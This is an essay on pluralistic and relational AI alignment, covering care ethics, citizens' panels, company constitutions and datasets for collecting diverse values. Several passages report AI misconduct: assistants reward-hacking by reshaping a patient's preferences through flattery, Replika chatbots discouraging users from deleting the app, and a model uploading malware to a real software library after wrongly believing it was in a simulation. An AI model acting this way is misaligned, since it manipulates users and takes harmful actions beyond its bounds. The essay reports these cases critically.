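In AI safety, "reward hacking" means scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. A standard example is a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so it can clean up more mess. Kirk and colleagues describe a social version, in which an AI system uses social cues to change what a person wants or how they judge the system. This gains the system a short-term reward, such as longer conversations or better ratings, but harms the person's long-term wellbeing.

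Suppose that in January the woman rates frank answers about her illness 8 out of 10 and reassuring ones 6. The assistant reassures her anyway, every evening for three months. By April she finds frank answers upsetting and rates them 4, while she rates reassuring ones 9. Suppose also that she would still have rated frank answers 8 if the assistant had given her those instead. Reassurance therefore earns the higher rating in the long run, 9 rather than 8. If asked in April, she would say she wants the reassurance she is getting, even though it is the worse answer by the standard she held in January.

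This can happen without anyone intending it. Training on single answers does not directly reward an assistant for changing a user over three months, but it can reward the flattery that has this effect. Kirk and colleagues note that flattery and excessive agreement already appear as by-products of training for approval. A company that trained its assistant to maximise ratings or conversation time over several months would directly reward changing the user.

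Influence is not always bad, however. The woman might have thought carefully about the odds and decided she no longer wanted to hear them every evening, and her ratings would be the same. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that legitimate changes of preference are hard to tell from undue influence. They suggest looking at three psychological needs: competence, autonomy and relatedness. Here, one could ask whether she still understands her treatment, whether avoiding the odds was her own decision, and whether she still talks to her husband and doctors about dying.

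Those needs can conflict with what she wants at the moment. Kirk and colleagues mention deliberate friction, which here might mean that the assistant asks her to write down a question for her oncologist before it offers an opinion. This could keep her in touch with the ward, or it could annoy her when she is tired at midnight. Earp and colleagues consider letting competent users authorise an assistant in advance to override them, as Ulysses had himself tied to the mast. In January she could tell it to keep giving her the frank version even if she later objects. But people learn things about being ill that they could not have known beforehand, so it isn't obvious that the assistant should follow her January instruction over her later objection.

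### The 6-Pack of Care

Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, and Caroline Green of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI have turned continual adjustment into a procedure called the "6-Pack of Care". They base it on the work of the political theorist Joan Tronto, who divides care into phases, from noticing a need to seeing how the person responds to the help. Tang (2026) traces the idea to Taiwan's response to scam advertisements, in which citizens drew up the recommendations. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI* presents the approach as a supplement to existing alignment methods.

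The project's website, Civic AI, lists practical tools for each step. An insurer that used them for the health assistant might proceed as follows.

1. Attentiveness. The developer first collects accounts from patients, relatives and nurses and maps where they agree and disagree. Under the instructions on Civic AI, contributors get receipts that show where their words appear, and they can correct mistakes. Serious harms and quiet voices get more time.
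2. Responsibility. The insurer signs a contract with real deadlines and places money in escrow, meaning that a third party holds it. It might lose the money if it left complaints unanswered for a month.
3. Competence. The developer makes the system's workings transparent, collects feedback quickly and installs automatic "circuit breakers". One of these might suspend advice on ending treatment when complaints pass a set number.
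4. Responsiveness. Patients and their families write the tests for the assistant, and anyone who challenges a result gets a clear public explanation. Their findings tell the developer what to look into next.
5. Solidarity. Patients can take their data to another assistant, and insurers share work on safety.
6. Symbiosis. The assistant serves a particular community for a limited time. Tang and Green compare it to a *kami*, in Japanese tradition the spirit of a place, which fades away without a fight when the community moves on. In practice the developer would give the assistant a narrow job and make it easy to switch off or replace.

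This approach differs from RLHF mainly in who judges the assistant. RLHF annotators don't have to learn what happened to a patient. Here, the people affected by the assistant's answers write the tests, and the insurer has to reply to them. A developer would also spend money on things that don't raise the assistant's ratings, such as receipts and public explanations, and would give up some growth by keeping the assistant local.

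Civic AI acknowledges that such boundaries take deliberate engineering. Commercial pressure also works against them, since a rival with no escrow or local limits can probably offer a cheaper product. A public insurer could write the requirements into its contracts, but a start-up selling AI companions to teenagers has little reason to adopt them unless the law or its customers require them.

Translating care ethics into software has other weak points, some of which Civic AI itself acknowledges. An assistant that readily accepts correction can become passive, and one with a bounded task can become insular. For example, an assistant that cared only for the patients on one ward would have no reason to consider the stranger elsewhere whose operation the insurer could fund.

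The project has applied the method to AI in social care. According to Civic AI, technology providers drafted a pledge, care professionals issued demands for training, accountability and investment, and people who receive care wrote a statement of what matters most to them. A separate working group then checked that the combined document reflected what each group had said. The groups were able to produce a shared text without giving up their separate ones, but this does not show whether an assistant built on that text would treat people better.

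### Testing claims about relationships

An auditor can put a thousand questions to an assistant in a day and count the bad answers, but finding out whether it has damaged a marriage or a patient's trust in her doctor requires following people for months. There is also no agreed measure of a healthy relationship. Kirk and colleagues point out that much of the research on human-computer interaction consists of single sessions. Studies of political persuasion by AI also typically test a single exchange, so they may underestimate how much an assistant can persuade someone over a long relationship.

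Defenders of relational accounts can reply that some of their claims are easy enough to test. A researcher could ask users which role they think an assistant fills and compare their answers with the provider's declaration. An insurer could randomly assign patients to a version with or without friction and check after six months how often they had spoken to their oncologists. If the friction made no difference, the case for it would be weaker.

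Someone still has to decide what counts as success. More calls to the oncologist could mean patients feel involved or that the assistant confuses them. Letting patients write the tests, as Tang and Green propose, gives that decision to the people affected, but patients who depend on the assistant may write tests it passes easily. According to the project's website, the measure of success is the health of relationships, not a score. But the website also offers metrics for each of the six steps, and those could become targets too.

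### Dependence and unequal power

A user who returns every evening, confides in an assistant and praises it may be in a good relationship or a harmful one. Kirk and colleagues quote the head of Replika, who described a companion that is always there and never criticises, and asked, "how can you not fall in love with that?" They also report that Replika's chatbots have directly discouraged users from deleting the app. Developers who judged relationships by warmth and loyalty would therefore reward behaviour that ought to worry them.

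Relational accounts reply that warmth is the wrong measure. They focus on a person's needs for competence, autonomy and relatedness, and therefore on what happens to that person outside the conversation. Portable data make it easier for people to leave an assistant. Earp and colleagues also want providers to disclose how a system makes money, because an assistant that carries advertising may give biased advice to people who think it cares about them.

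These remedies help less when the user has no good alternative. The woman could download her conversations, but if her insurer offers the only assistant that can see her medical records, she will probably stay. She would learn from disclosure that the insurer saves money when she chooses hospice, but she may have guessed that already. Relational accounts describe this imbalance well, but correcting it takes someone with power over the insurer, such as a regulator or a court.

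### Whether an AI system can be a party to a relationship

Human care involves concern for another person for their own sake, and in close relationships both people usually have needs. Earp and colleagues assume that current AI systems have no feelings and no welfare, so a user can neither help nor hurt them in the ordinary sense. Such systems also cannot recognise that they owe somebody something, though they can produce sentences that imitate this recognition. If this is right, it may be a mistake to speak of a relationship with an assistant, and "relational alignment" would rest on that mistake.

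Kirk and colleagues answer that the user's perception of a relationship is what matters. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a chatbot that used simple rules to imitate a psychotherapist. His secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. One-sided attachments like this can affect a person's behaviour and wellbeing. Tang and Green's project similarly asks developers to build the structure of care into AI, such as noticing needs and answering complaints, and its website makes clear that the AI is not asked to feel care.

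Both replies give developers a reason to study how people relate to an assistant, but neither establishes that the assistant can owe anyone anything. Traditions also differ on what a relationship requires. Earp and colleagues observe that, in Ubuntu thought, it is doubtful that AI can take part in the relationships that make someone a person, and that a Confucian might urge caution because a machine lacks genuine feeling. In Japan, by contrast, people have held funerals for robot companions.

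A relational account can treat the assistant as a connection between a woman and her husband, doctors and insurer, rather than as a party to those relationships. If the assistant then gives her a misleading survival figure, the insurer and the developer owe her a correction.

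## Who takes part and whether their decisions bind

Suppose the health insurer agrees that other people should help write the assistant's rule on ending treatment, and sets up a panel. The panel could be made up of people who use the assistant, people who don't use it but are affected by it, adults drawn at random, or delegates from organisations such as the patients' association. These panels would probably write different rules. Whichever panel it chose, the insurer could still keep its existing rule instead of adopting the panel's.

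Users know how the assistant behaves and are the easiest to reach, because the insurer can put a question on their screens. But patients who disliked the assistant may have stopped using it, so a panel of users may overrepresent satisfied patients. It will also leave out the husband who nurses the woman at home and the stranger whose operation the insurer could fund. People like them may see costs that users miss, but they are hard to find, and the insurer has no list of the people its savings could help.

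Random selection, also called sortition, stops the insurer from picking people it expects to agree. *Reimagining Democracy for AI* argues that citizens' assemblies have democratic legitimacy because their members are far more representative than those of a standard elected body. A random sample can still miss small groups. If one adult in 500 has advanced cancer, a random panel of 100 adults has an 82% chance of including no one who has it. Organisers can reserve seats for patients, but they then have to decide which other groups deserve seats.

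Organised groups have knowledge and staff, and they can keep complaining after a panel has disbanded. But they speak mainly for their members, and patients who are too ill for meetings may have little influence over their own association. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* observes that much prominent research on AI and democracy concentrates on random selection and deliberation, and that these ideas have inspired AI companies to fund research. The companies' interest is not by itself a reason to trust the method, since a panel of strangers that disbands after three weekends is easier for a company to deal with than a union.

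### Aligned for whom, and at what cost

The choice of panel matters more if a system is always aligned for particular people and to some degree, as LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*. Like Kolt, he starts from the principal-agent framework. On his definition, an alignment problem can arise whenever an AI system's objective differs from what its principals really want, or when the system and its principals have different information. He sorts these problems along three axes.

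The objectives axis covers the gap between a goal and the measurable stand-in that a developer trains on. LaCroix's main example is predictive policing, which aims to reduce crime. The software learns from arrest records, which reflect where officers have been more than where crimes happen. It sends more officers to neighbourhoods they already patrol heavily, they make more arrests there, and the new records make those neighbourhoods look even more dangerous.

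The information axis covers what people cannot see or check. A regulator may be unable to verify that an answer about hospice served the patient, and it may be impossible to observe how the assistant arrived at it. The insurer may have bought the model without knowing its weaknesses. Economists call these problems non-verifiability, moral hazard and adverse selection, respectively. LaCroix argues that they can cause misalignment even when the objective is perfect.

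The principals axis concerns whose interests count. LaCroix divides people into "shareholders", who make, deploy, use, regulate or profit from a system, and "stakeholders", whom it affects. He counts both as principals, so the woman with cancer is a principal in his sense even when her oncologist types the question. The division is awkward for his purposes because it puts a patient who types a question in the same group as the insurer's finance department. He allows shareholders and stakeholders to overlap, though, and expects the most serious misalignment where they are distinct.

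Progress on one axis can undo progress on another. If the insurer adds relatives and strangers to its panel, more interests count, but the developer will find it harder to write a single objective that serves them all. So LaCroix asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what harms. The health assistant might be aligned enough for the insurer, which saves money, and for patients who want a plain recommendation, but not for patients who feel pushed towards hospice. He also includes harms to people far from the ward, such as underpaid workers who supply data and communities that suffer from mining and carbon emissions.

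LaCroix expects alignment to get harder as systems become more general, spread to more settings and affect more varied people. He attributes part of the success of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, to its narrow task and few direct stakeholders. He offers the pattern as a structural claim, not a theorem. Comparing protein folding with conversation can only illustrate it, because the two differ in many other ways.

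LaCroix argues less convincingly that nobody can measure misalignment for sufficiently complex goals, even in principle. He reasons that if engineers could reliably measure the gap between a goal and its stand-in, they could use that measure to build a better stand-in. But some good measures are too slow to train on. The insurer could learn a lot about its assistant's advice by interviewing bereaved families a year later, but engineers couldn't wait a year for each training signal.

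In LaCroix's framework, Gabriel and Keeling's fair process works mainly on the principals axis, so a panel is not enough on its own. Even if everyone accepts the panel's rule, the developer may train on a poor proxy for it, and the members may have no way to find out. Alongside public participation, LaCroix therefore wants audits and incident reports to improve information, and review boards, regulators and liability law to control objectives.

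### Informing, consulting and deciding

In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on citizen participation in urban programmes, published *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*. Her ladder has eight rungs. On the bottom two (manipulation and therapy), officials use a committee to win people over or to "cure" them of their complaints. She called the next three (informing, consultation and placation) degrees of tokenism. Citizens have real power over the outcome only on the top three (partnership, delegated power and citizen control).

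If the insurer announces and explains its hospice rule, it informs the panel's members. If it asks for their comments but can reject them, it consults the members. If it cannot change the rule without their vote, they decide. Placation, just above consultation, would mean giving patients two of the twenty seats on the insurer's own committee, where the other eighteen members can outvote them.

Arnstein's ladder measures how much power participants have, not how well they represent anyone. Twenty friends of the insurer's chairman could have full control over the rule, while a perfectly representative panel might only comment on it. Reaching more people does not move an exercise up the ladder either. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, hopes that AI will allow new consultative methods that gather and act on public opinion at a scale that was previously impossible, but participants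 would still be giving advice, however many took part.

Arnstein acknowledged that her ladder of citizen participation simplifies, because it treats citizens and officials as two uniform blocs. The top rung, full citizen control, is also not always best. A panel with full control could vote to keep terminal diagnoses from patients, and many ill people would rather have a good rule written by someone else than a seat on a committee.

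### Stakeholders who shaped an allocation rule

In *WeBuildAI*, Min Kyung Lee and co-authors (2019) gave stakeholders unusually direct influence over an algorithm. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit whose volunteers drive surplus food from donors to organisations that feed people. Someone has to choose the recipient of each donation. Delivering to a nearby shelter saves the volunteer time, but a pantry across town may serve a poorer neighbourhood and have gone weeks without a delivery.

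Lee and co-authors asked staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations how to make this choice. Each participant compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in features such as travel time, local poverty and the time since the last donation. The researchers trained a small model to predict each person's choices. Participants could also write their own scoring rule and pick whichever version represented them better. When a new donation arrived, everyone's models ranked the recipients, and a formal voting rule combined the rankings into a list of recommendations.

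The participants also decided how much each group's vote should count. They gave the organisation's staff the most weight, so they did not assume that equal votes were the fairest. A donor who donates leftover bread once a month may reasonably want less say than a dispatcher who handles every delivery.

Participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs, and Lee and co-authors report that the resulting algorithm distributed food more fairly. The process also revealed inconsistencies in how the organisation's staff had been making decisions. But few people took part, and the organisation had invited them. This was a partnership on Arnstein's ladder, although the organisation could have ended it by no longer using the algorithm.

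The task also suited the method, because the algorithm ranked recipients on a short list of features and participants could see what they were deciding. An assistant that writes to frightened people has no short list of features to rank on. The case fits LaCroix's expectation that alignment is easier with a narrow task and few stakeholders. That is a reason not to expect the same success with a general-purpose chatbot.

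### Participation used as cover

Companies can also benefit from participation without giving anything up. Mona Sloane and co-authors (2020) call this "participation-washing" in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, which distinguishes participation as work, as consultation and as justice. People who label images or solve picture puzzles to log in to a website already participate in machine learning as workers, often without being paid or even knowing it. A patient who corrects the assistant's answers about hospice is testing the product for free, and the insurer can call this patient involvement. Participation as justice would need a lasting relationship in which the affected people share power.

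In *Power to the People?* (2022), Abeba Birhane and co-authors distinguish participation that improves an algorithm's performance from participation that improves the design process or lets a community explore its own needs. One of their cases is Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that built speech technology for the Māori language. About 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours of speech in ten days, and the broadcaster kept control of the recordings rather than handing them to outside companies. An outside company could have collected the same recordings and built an equally accurate system, but the speakers' community would have had no say in how the system was used. Birhane and co-authors also warn that institutions can co-opt participation and that it cannot solve every problem with AI.

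Community control of this kind seems to be rare. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, by Fernando Delgado and co-authors (2023), draws on a review of 80 research articles and interviews with 12 researchers and practitioners. It uses a scale that runs from consulting people, to including them, to collaborating with them, to letting them own the project. Most projects were near the consulting end. Participants might comment on an interface or state their preferences, but they seldom helped decide whether to build the system at all. Published articles probably overstate how much participation there is, since companies that consult nobody have little to publish about it.

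Designers also use stand-ins for the people affected. The models in *WeBuildAI* are an unusually careful example because each person helped build and check their own model. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels criticize AI simulations that replace citizens' voices. In the same series, Micah Sifry and Aaron Maniam draw on the Obama administration's and Singapore's online platforms to warn that people can take part in large numbers without influencing anything, unless an institution has committed to acting on what they say.

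### Participation in general-purpose models

The health insurer can say what its panel is for, but a company that trains a general-purpose language model cannot list all the uses its customers will find for it or all the people those uses will affect. Harini Suresh and co-authors (2024) conclude in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* that affected communities cannot meaningfully shape a model meant to work everywhere, because participation depends on a context and the model is designed without one.

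The proposal has three layers. The general model is the foundation. Above it is a "subfloor", where people in one field, such as clinical care, develop shared tools, norms and governance. On the "surface", the people affected by one application shape how it uses the model. At the subfloor, patients and nurses from many hospitals could agree that no assistant may invent survival figures. At the surface, the insurer's patients could decide whether their assistant mentions hospice. The insurer could build on the shared work, and the patients would be answering a question they understand.

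However, decisions in the foundation layer limit what people can choose in the layers above it. According to Origo's *A Microsoft meghúzta a vörös vonalat* (2026), Microsoft's draft code for its own models sets limits that users and companies building on the models could not switch off, and it also rules out romantic role-play. Adults who wanted a companion app with romantic role-play could not restore it by voting in the surface layer. Suresh and co-authors' layers give people more to decide, but the developer still makes the decisions that apply to everyone.

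Atoosa Kasirzadeh's framework, COMAL, tests how far a project that calls itself pluralistic or collective deserves the name. Applied to the insurer's panel, its five parts cover what kinds of values the panel considers (criteria), whose values they are (origin), how the organisers record them (measurement) and combine them (aggregation), and why anyone should accept the result (legitimacy). *Value pluralism and AI value alignment* argues that the range of possible pluralistic values is vastly larger than people usually recognise, so a project can go well beyond the developer's own values and still be "democratically suspect". For example, an insurer that surveyed a representative sample about comfort and cost would miss the values of patients who think about dying mainly as a religious matter. The standard is demanding, and the panel could fall short on all five points and still be fairer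 than letting the finance department decide.

### The case against democratising AI

In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, Johannes Himmelreich (2023) rejects the idea that more people should take a direct part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. He does not oppose democracy or regulation.

He argues that the demand is weakly grounded because it does not meet a real need for legitimation. A state needs democratic legitimacy because it has power over people, but software that sharpens photographs has hardly any. He also considers the demand redundant, since legislatures, courts and agencies already govern the areas in which people use AI. Participation takes time and money, which he argues leads to injustice, for instance because well-off people can more easily spare an evening for a meeting. He also calls the demand morally myopic, because a public that concentrates on AI may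 overlook other problems and popular decisions can create moral problems of their own.

The argument about legitimacy works less well for the health assistant than for the photographs, because a public insurer has power over its patients and they cannot easily leave. *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) claims more broadly that the people who live inside AI companies' ecosystems have "no exit and no voice". That is too strong for someone who can switch chatbots in a minute, but more plausible for someone whose employer, bank and hospital all use the same model.

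Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, responds to the redundancy objection by arguing that existing institutions are inadequate. He says that government policy is falling further behind AI development and that much of the public would reject whatever Congress decided. He adds that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that democratic institutions might shape AI constitutions but doubts that today's legislatures have the capacity. Himmelreich could answer that this is a reason to repair the legislatures, since voters can at least remove a legislator but not a randomly chosen citizen.

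A small panel also costs much less than asking everyone, and paying its members makes it easier for poorer people to attend. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* proposes reducing the burden further by limiting the assembly's tasks. An assembly could set bounds before an emergency, let officials act quickly within them, and later judge whether the institutions behaved legitimately. Himmelreich's objections are strong against involving the whole public in every design decision, but much weaker against a few paid panels with narrow powers over systems that people cannot avoid.

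### How Anthropic and Microsoft wrote their rules

Anthropic published its current constitution for Claude in January 2026. Landemore writes in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that a small internal team wrote it, with input from the model and a handful of outside experts. The Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) reports more than a dozen external reviewers, including the Harvard law teachers Jonathan Zittrain and Jordi Weinstock, a California judge and a Vatican official. In both accounts, Anthropic made the decisions and the experts' role was to comment. Claude's users had no formal part in it, although Anthropic had trained a test model in 2023 on principles gathered from about 1,000 Americans. Zittrain says that Anthropic has openly acknowledged that its constitution does not flow from the governed.

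Microsoft published a draft of its Humanist AI Code of Conduct on 14 September 2026. The Straits Times' *Microsoft joins AI firms calling for caution with cutting-edge models* reports that the company consulted experts in law, ethics and philosophy as well as business leaders. Exame's *O plano da Microsoft para uma IA poderosa* (2026) describes a 37-page draft, open to public comment for six weeks, that covers Microsoft's own "MAI" models. Microsoft has not trained any model on the draft. Origo expects a revised version by the end of the year, in time for models that Microsoft develops from 2027.

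Members of the public can object to Microsoft's rules before the rules affect a model. This is consultation in Arnstein's sense, because the company still chooses which comments to adopt. Most people who comment on a 37-page document within six weeks will also have the time and a professional reason to do so. Microsoft could show that the consultation mattered by publishing the comments and explaining which ones changed the text.

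Some of the rules would probably be the same under any process, since few people want a chatbot to help build biological weapons. People can reasonably disagree about others. Microsoft and Anthropic, for example, have given their models different positions on AI consciousness and moral status, and neither let the public decide. Microsoft's draft holds that AI is not conscious and forbids its models to claim feelings, while Anthropic's constitution calls the company "deeply uncertain" about Claude's moral status.

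Even if people had a binding say over such a document, they would not fully control the model. Neerav Kingsland of Anthropic told the Harvard audience that he would not claim Claude follows the constitution all the time. In one case, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 wrongly convinced itself that it was working on a simulated internet and uploaded malware to a real public software library. The Harvard Gazette notes that this arguably broke one of the constitution's hard constraints. A citizens' body that wrote a constitution would also need test results and access to the model to tell whether the constitution had any effect.

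### Three proposals for citizens' bodies

A company can promise to follow a public vote and still set the conditions under which the result binds it. Facebook once let users vote on its policies, but the result was binding only if 30% of users took part, and in the last vote, in 2012, fewer than 1% did. Frazier blames low turnout for the failure. He also doubts the Oversight Board, which the company (now Meta) later created to review content decisions, because its elite members have no direct connection to users and cannot handle all the appeals.

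Frazier and Landemore each propose a citizens' body that does not belong to one company. The Citizens' Track, a campaign to give ordinary people a place in international AI governance, also proposes one. Davies describes the campaign in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*.

| Proposal | Who takes part | What they decide | If a developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' Track (Davies) | Members of community assemblies around the world | What to put before global bodies | Public pressure, community audits and "civic power" |
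| Global process (Landemore) | Users of AI platforms, then online participants and citizens' assemblies | A global constitution for AI | A loss of reputation, and perhaps of access to research and chips |
| People's AI Constitution Council (Frazier) | 100 Americans, selected at random for two years | Which three constitutions qualify a model for federal contracts | It loses contracts that require one of them |

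The Citizens' Track starts with local meetings. The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026) explains that "docking points" would connect them to global institutions and ensure that the institutions respond as well as listen. One such institution is the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where organised groups could already take part and the campaign wants everyone else to be able to as well. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, the Dialogue's first meeting brought delegations from 163 countries and more than 1,000 stakeholder organisations to Geneva in July 2026.

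An assembly of patients in Nairobi could then send its conclusions on medical chatbots to Geneva and expect an answer. But the Global Dialogue does not control any developer, so it could not give the patients what they ask for even if the link between them worked perfectly. In September, the campaign's website, Citizens' Track on AI, was still inviting people to help design a toolkit for the assemblies. The toolkit may be most immediately useful locally, where residents might persuade a hospital or a town council that buys AI systems.

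Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, proposes a faster start, in which companies such as OpenAI and Google would use their own chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should and should not do. AI models would turn the answers into an interim draft within months, and people would then debate it online. If time allowed, citizens' assemblies in every country would feed into a global assembly, ideally convened by the UN, that could ratify, amend or replace the draft.

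The first stage selects people by whether they use a few companies' products, and the same companies would control the models that summarise the answers. Landemore concedes that the draft would have limited legitimacy. She replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women and that later generations corrected this without discarding the constitutions. But the correction took more than 130 years in the United States, and she herself thinks that AI may leave the world little time to act.

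She compares the force of the final document to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court would enforce the document, but governments and campaigners could cite it, and a company that ignored it would damage its reputation. She adds that those who refuse to take part could lose access to joint safety research or favourable supplies of chips. That would be real pressure, but it would come from the governments and companies that control the chips, not from the assembly.

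In a later essay, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang explain how an assembly might influence developers without commanding them. They compare the race to build powerful AI to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters must all cooperate to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone. Suppose a company gains 4 if it and its rival both slow down, 2 if it races, whatever the rival does, and nothing if it slows down alone. It should slow down if it thinks the rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. Landemore and Tang argue that independent evaluators could check what each side is doing, and that a citizens' assembly independent of companies and governments could act as a witness whom all sides believe.

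The argument depends on the payoffs. If racing against a slower rival is worth 5 to the company instead of 2, the company does better by racing, whatever the rival does, and a witness won't change its decision. Landemore and Tang assume that a temporary lead is worth less than a shared slowdown, because the race might ruin everyone, including the leader. A developer that thinks the danger is small has no reason to accept that assumption.

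Frazier's council would have the most power over developers. Its 100 members would spend three months learning about AI and then choose three constitutions from candidates submitted by AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who gather 100,000 signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, would assess how models trained on each one perform. Developers could train on something else, but would then be ineligible for federal contracts that require one of the chosen constitutions. Frazier expects few to do so, and he thinks private buyers would come to prefer the same standard.

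The council would have less power choosing among candidates than it would have writing one itself. If AI companies submit the most polished candidates, the council may approve what the companies would have done anyway, and a developer can still pick whichever of the three suits it best. Experts in government and industry would also prepare the members' training materials. The government would have to adopt the procurement rule, so the plan depends on the institutions whose failure Frazier gives as a reason for it. Only Americans would sit on the council, although patients in Kenya may also use a model trained for US agencies.

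Other large buyers could use the same method without waiting for Congress. The public health insurer's contract could require the developer to follow the panel's rule on hospice, let auditors test the assistant against it, and lose part of its fee if the assistant fails. This would bind the developer for as long as it wanted the insurer's business, but the insurer could leave the clause out of the next contract unless a law or a court required it.

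## Collecting values from people who disagree

Once the insurer has chosen its panel, it has to decide what to ask the members. It could have them rate the assistant's answers, choose between two answers, state what they value, or explain their reasons.

| What the insurer collects | What the woman with cancer might give | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 80 out of 100 for the answer that describes each course, 30 for the one that recommends hospice | Her reasons, and whether her 80 means the same as her neighbour's |
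| Pairwise choices | The first answer over the second | How strongly she prefers it, and whether she would accept either |
| Stated values | "Respect patients" | What respect requires when she asks about stopping chemotherapy |
| Reasons | "I need to know what my days at home would be like" | An easy way to add her view to other people's |

Ratings hold more information than choices. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) point out in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* that an analyst can turn ratings into a ranking but not a ranking into ratings. However, rating an answer takes more thought than choosing one, which makes ratings noisier. Stated values can cover questions that nobody thought to test, but they are often too vague to train on. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) note in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* that the principles Anthropic gathered from the public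 included "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should always do the right thing."

People asked for their judgments seldom write the questions. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe that annotators' judgments become the "human preferences" that guide training, while a project manager or client often decides which values take priority. If the insurer asks patients only whether an answer is clear, it will not learn whether they think the answer should mention hospice.

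### How a majority label erases a minority

Suppose five raters judge whether an answer about hospice puts pressure on the patient. Three strongly disagree that it does, and two, who have each nursed a dying parent, strongly agree. A developer who takes the majority vote records "no pressure", the same label as if all five had seen none. If the raters split this way on 1,000 answers, the two who nursed a parent supply 2,000 of the 5,000 judgments but have no effect on the labels.

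Averaging has a different fault, because it can produce a rating that nobody gave. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), three ones and two fives average 2.6, which rounds to 3, or "neutral". If the developer keeps all five ratings and records who gave each one, the data can at least show whether the same two people are in the minority every time.

Majority voting corrects plain mistakes, such as two raters misreading a table of survival figures. But a label alone does not show whether a rater who disagreed with the majority made a mistake or had different priorities.

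### PRISM and the people behind the ratings

PRISM was an early effort to link each judgment to the person who made it. In late 2023, Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries, including samples roughly matched to the census in the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants described themselves and said what they wanted from a language model. The researchers then asked them to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something that people around them disagree on. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The resulting dataset contains 8,011 conversations, with every rating linked to a pseudonymous profile.

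Groups differed somewhat in what they talked about. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did, older people talked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked about abortion more often than people from any other region. Preferences for models also varied by region. One small model from Meta ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and one from the French company Mistral ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of these ranking differences may be due to chance, since rankings based on only 100 people were unstable.

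Kirk and colleagues also tested what happens when some people choose a model for everybody. They repeatedly drew small groups from the American sample, found the model each group rated highest on average, and measured how well it suited others. When only men chose, the American sample as a whole tended to be less satisfied. When 100 White participants chose, average satisfaction across the whole sample was higher than when 100 representative participants chose, but people who were not White were less satisfied.

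An American participant who saw the most popular model next to three random others would pick it 45% of the time, which is well above the 25% expected by chance but short of a majority. PRISM's participants were disproportionately White, Western and educated. Its models are long out of date, so its rankings are no longer a guide to which model to use, but its tests of who benefits from whose choices remain useful.

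### When every candidate answer is alike

People can only choose from the answers they see. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If the model writes four secular replies, a religious annotator will choose one of them, and the data will not show that she wanted a reply that affirmed her faith.

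To find out how common this is, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They wrote 60 everyday requests, such as asking for travel tips or help with writing. Each came with one balanced answer, two answers from opposite ends of a scale of values, and a language model's ordinary answer. Each participant picked a favourite answer to each of 20 requests. The analysis used two scales from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress personal autonomy.

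In every country, most people were near the middle, but substantial numbers were in each of the four corners. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same requests. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell in the secular, self-expression corner, and they matched only 41% of people's scores. The main analysis excluded cases in which a participant had picked the model's ordinary answer, so the other 59% were not necessarily unhappy with what models usually write. The models leaned that way less strongly in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values.

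Developers usually get candidate answers by running a model several times with some randomness in its choice of words. This changes the wording more than the values. On average across models, only 15% of sets of four answers produced this way included at least one that expressed traditional values. Zhang and colleagues propose "negatively correlated sampling", in which having one kind of answer in a set makes similar answers less likely to appear in it. In the simplest version, the developer asks one model to write four answers at once that represent diverse values. This raised the share of sets that included traditional values to 60%, and the share that included survival values from 30% to 53%.

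They also checked whether a model could learn more from the new sets. For opening questions from PRISM, they had a judge based on OpenAI's GPT-4o choose the candidate answer closest to a given value, such as tradition, and then trained other models on these choices. Models trained on ordinary candidates beat the originals only about half the time, even when the candidates came from 21 different models. Models trained on negatively correlated candidates from a single model beat the originals about 70 to 90% of the time. Because the same judge made the training choices and scored the results, the experiment tests whether the data can teach a model a value, not whether people who hold that value would like the model's answers.

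The researchers used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators. The annotators came from the same five countries as the survey participants but were a separate group. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and annotators explained 44% of their choices in their own words. At least ten people made comparisons for each of 2,582 opening questions, so researchers can see how opinion divides on a single question. HH, an earlier dataset of similar size, has 115 annotators and doesn't separate judgments by annotator.

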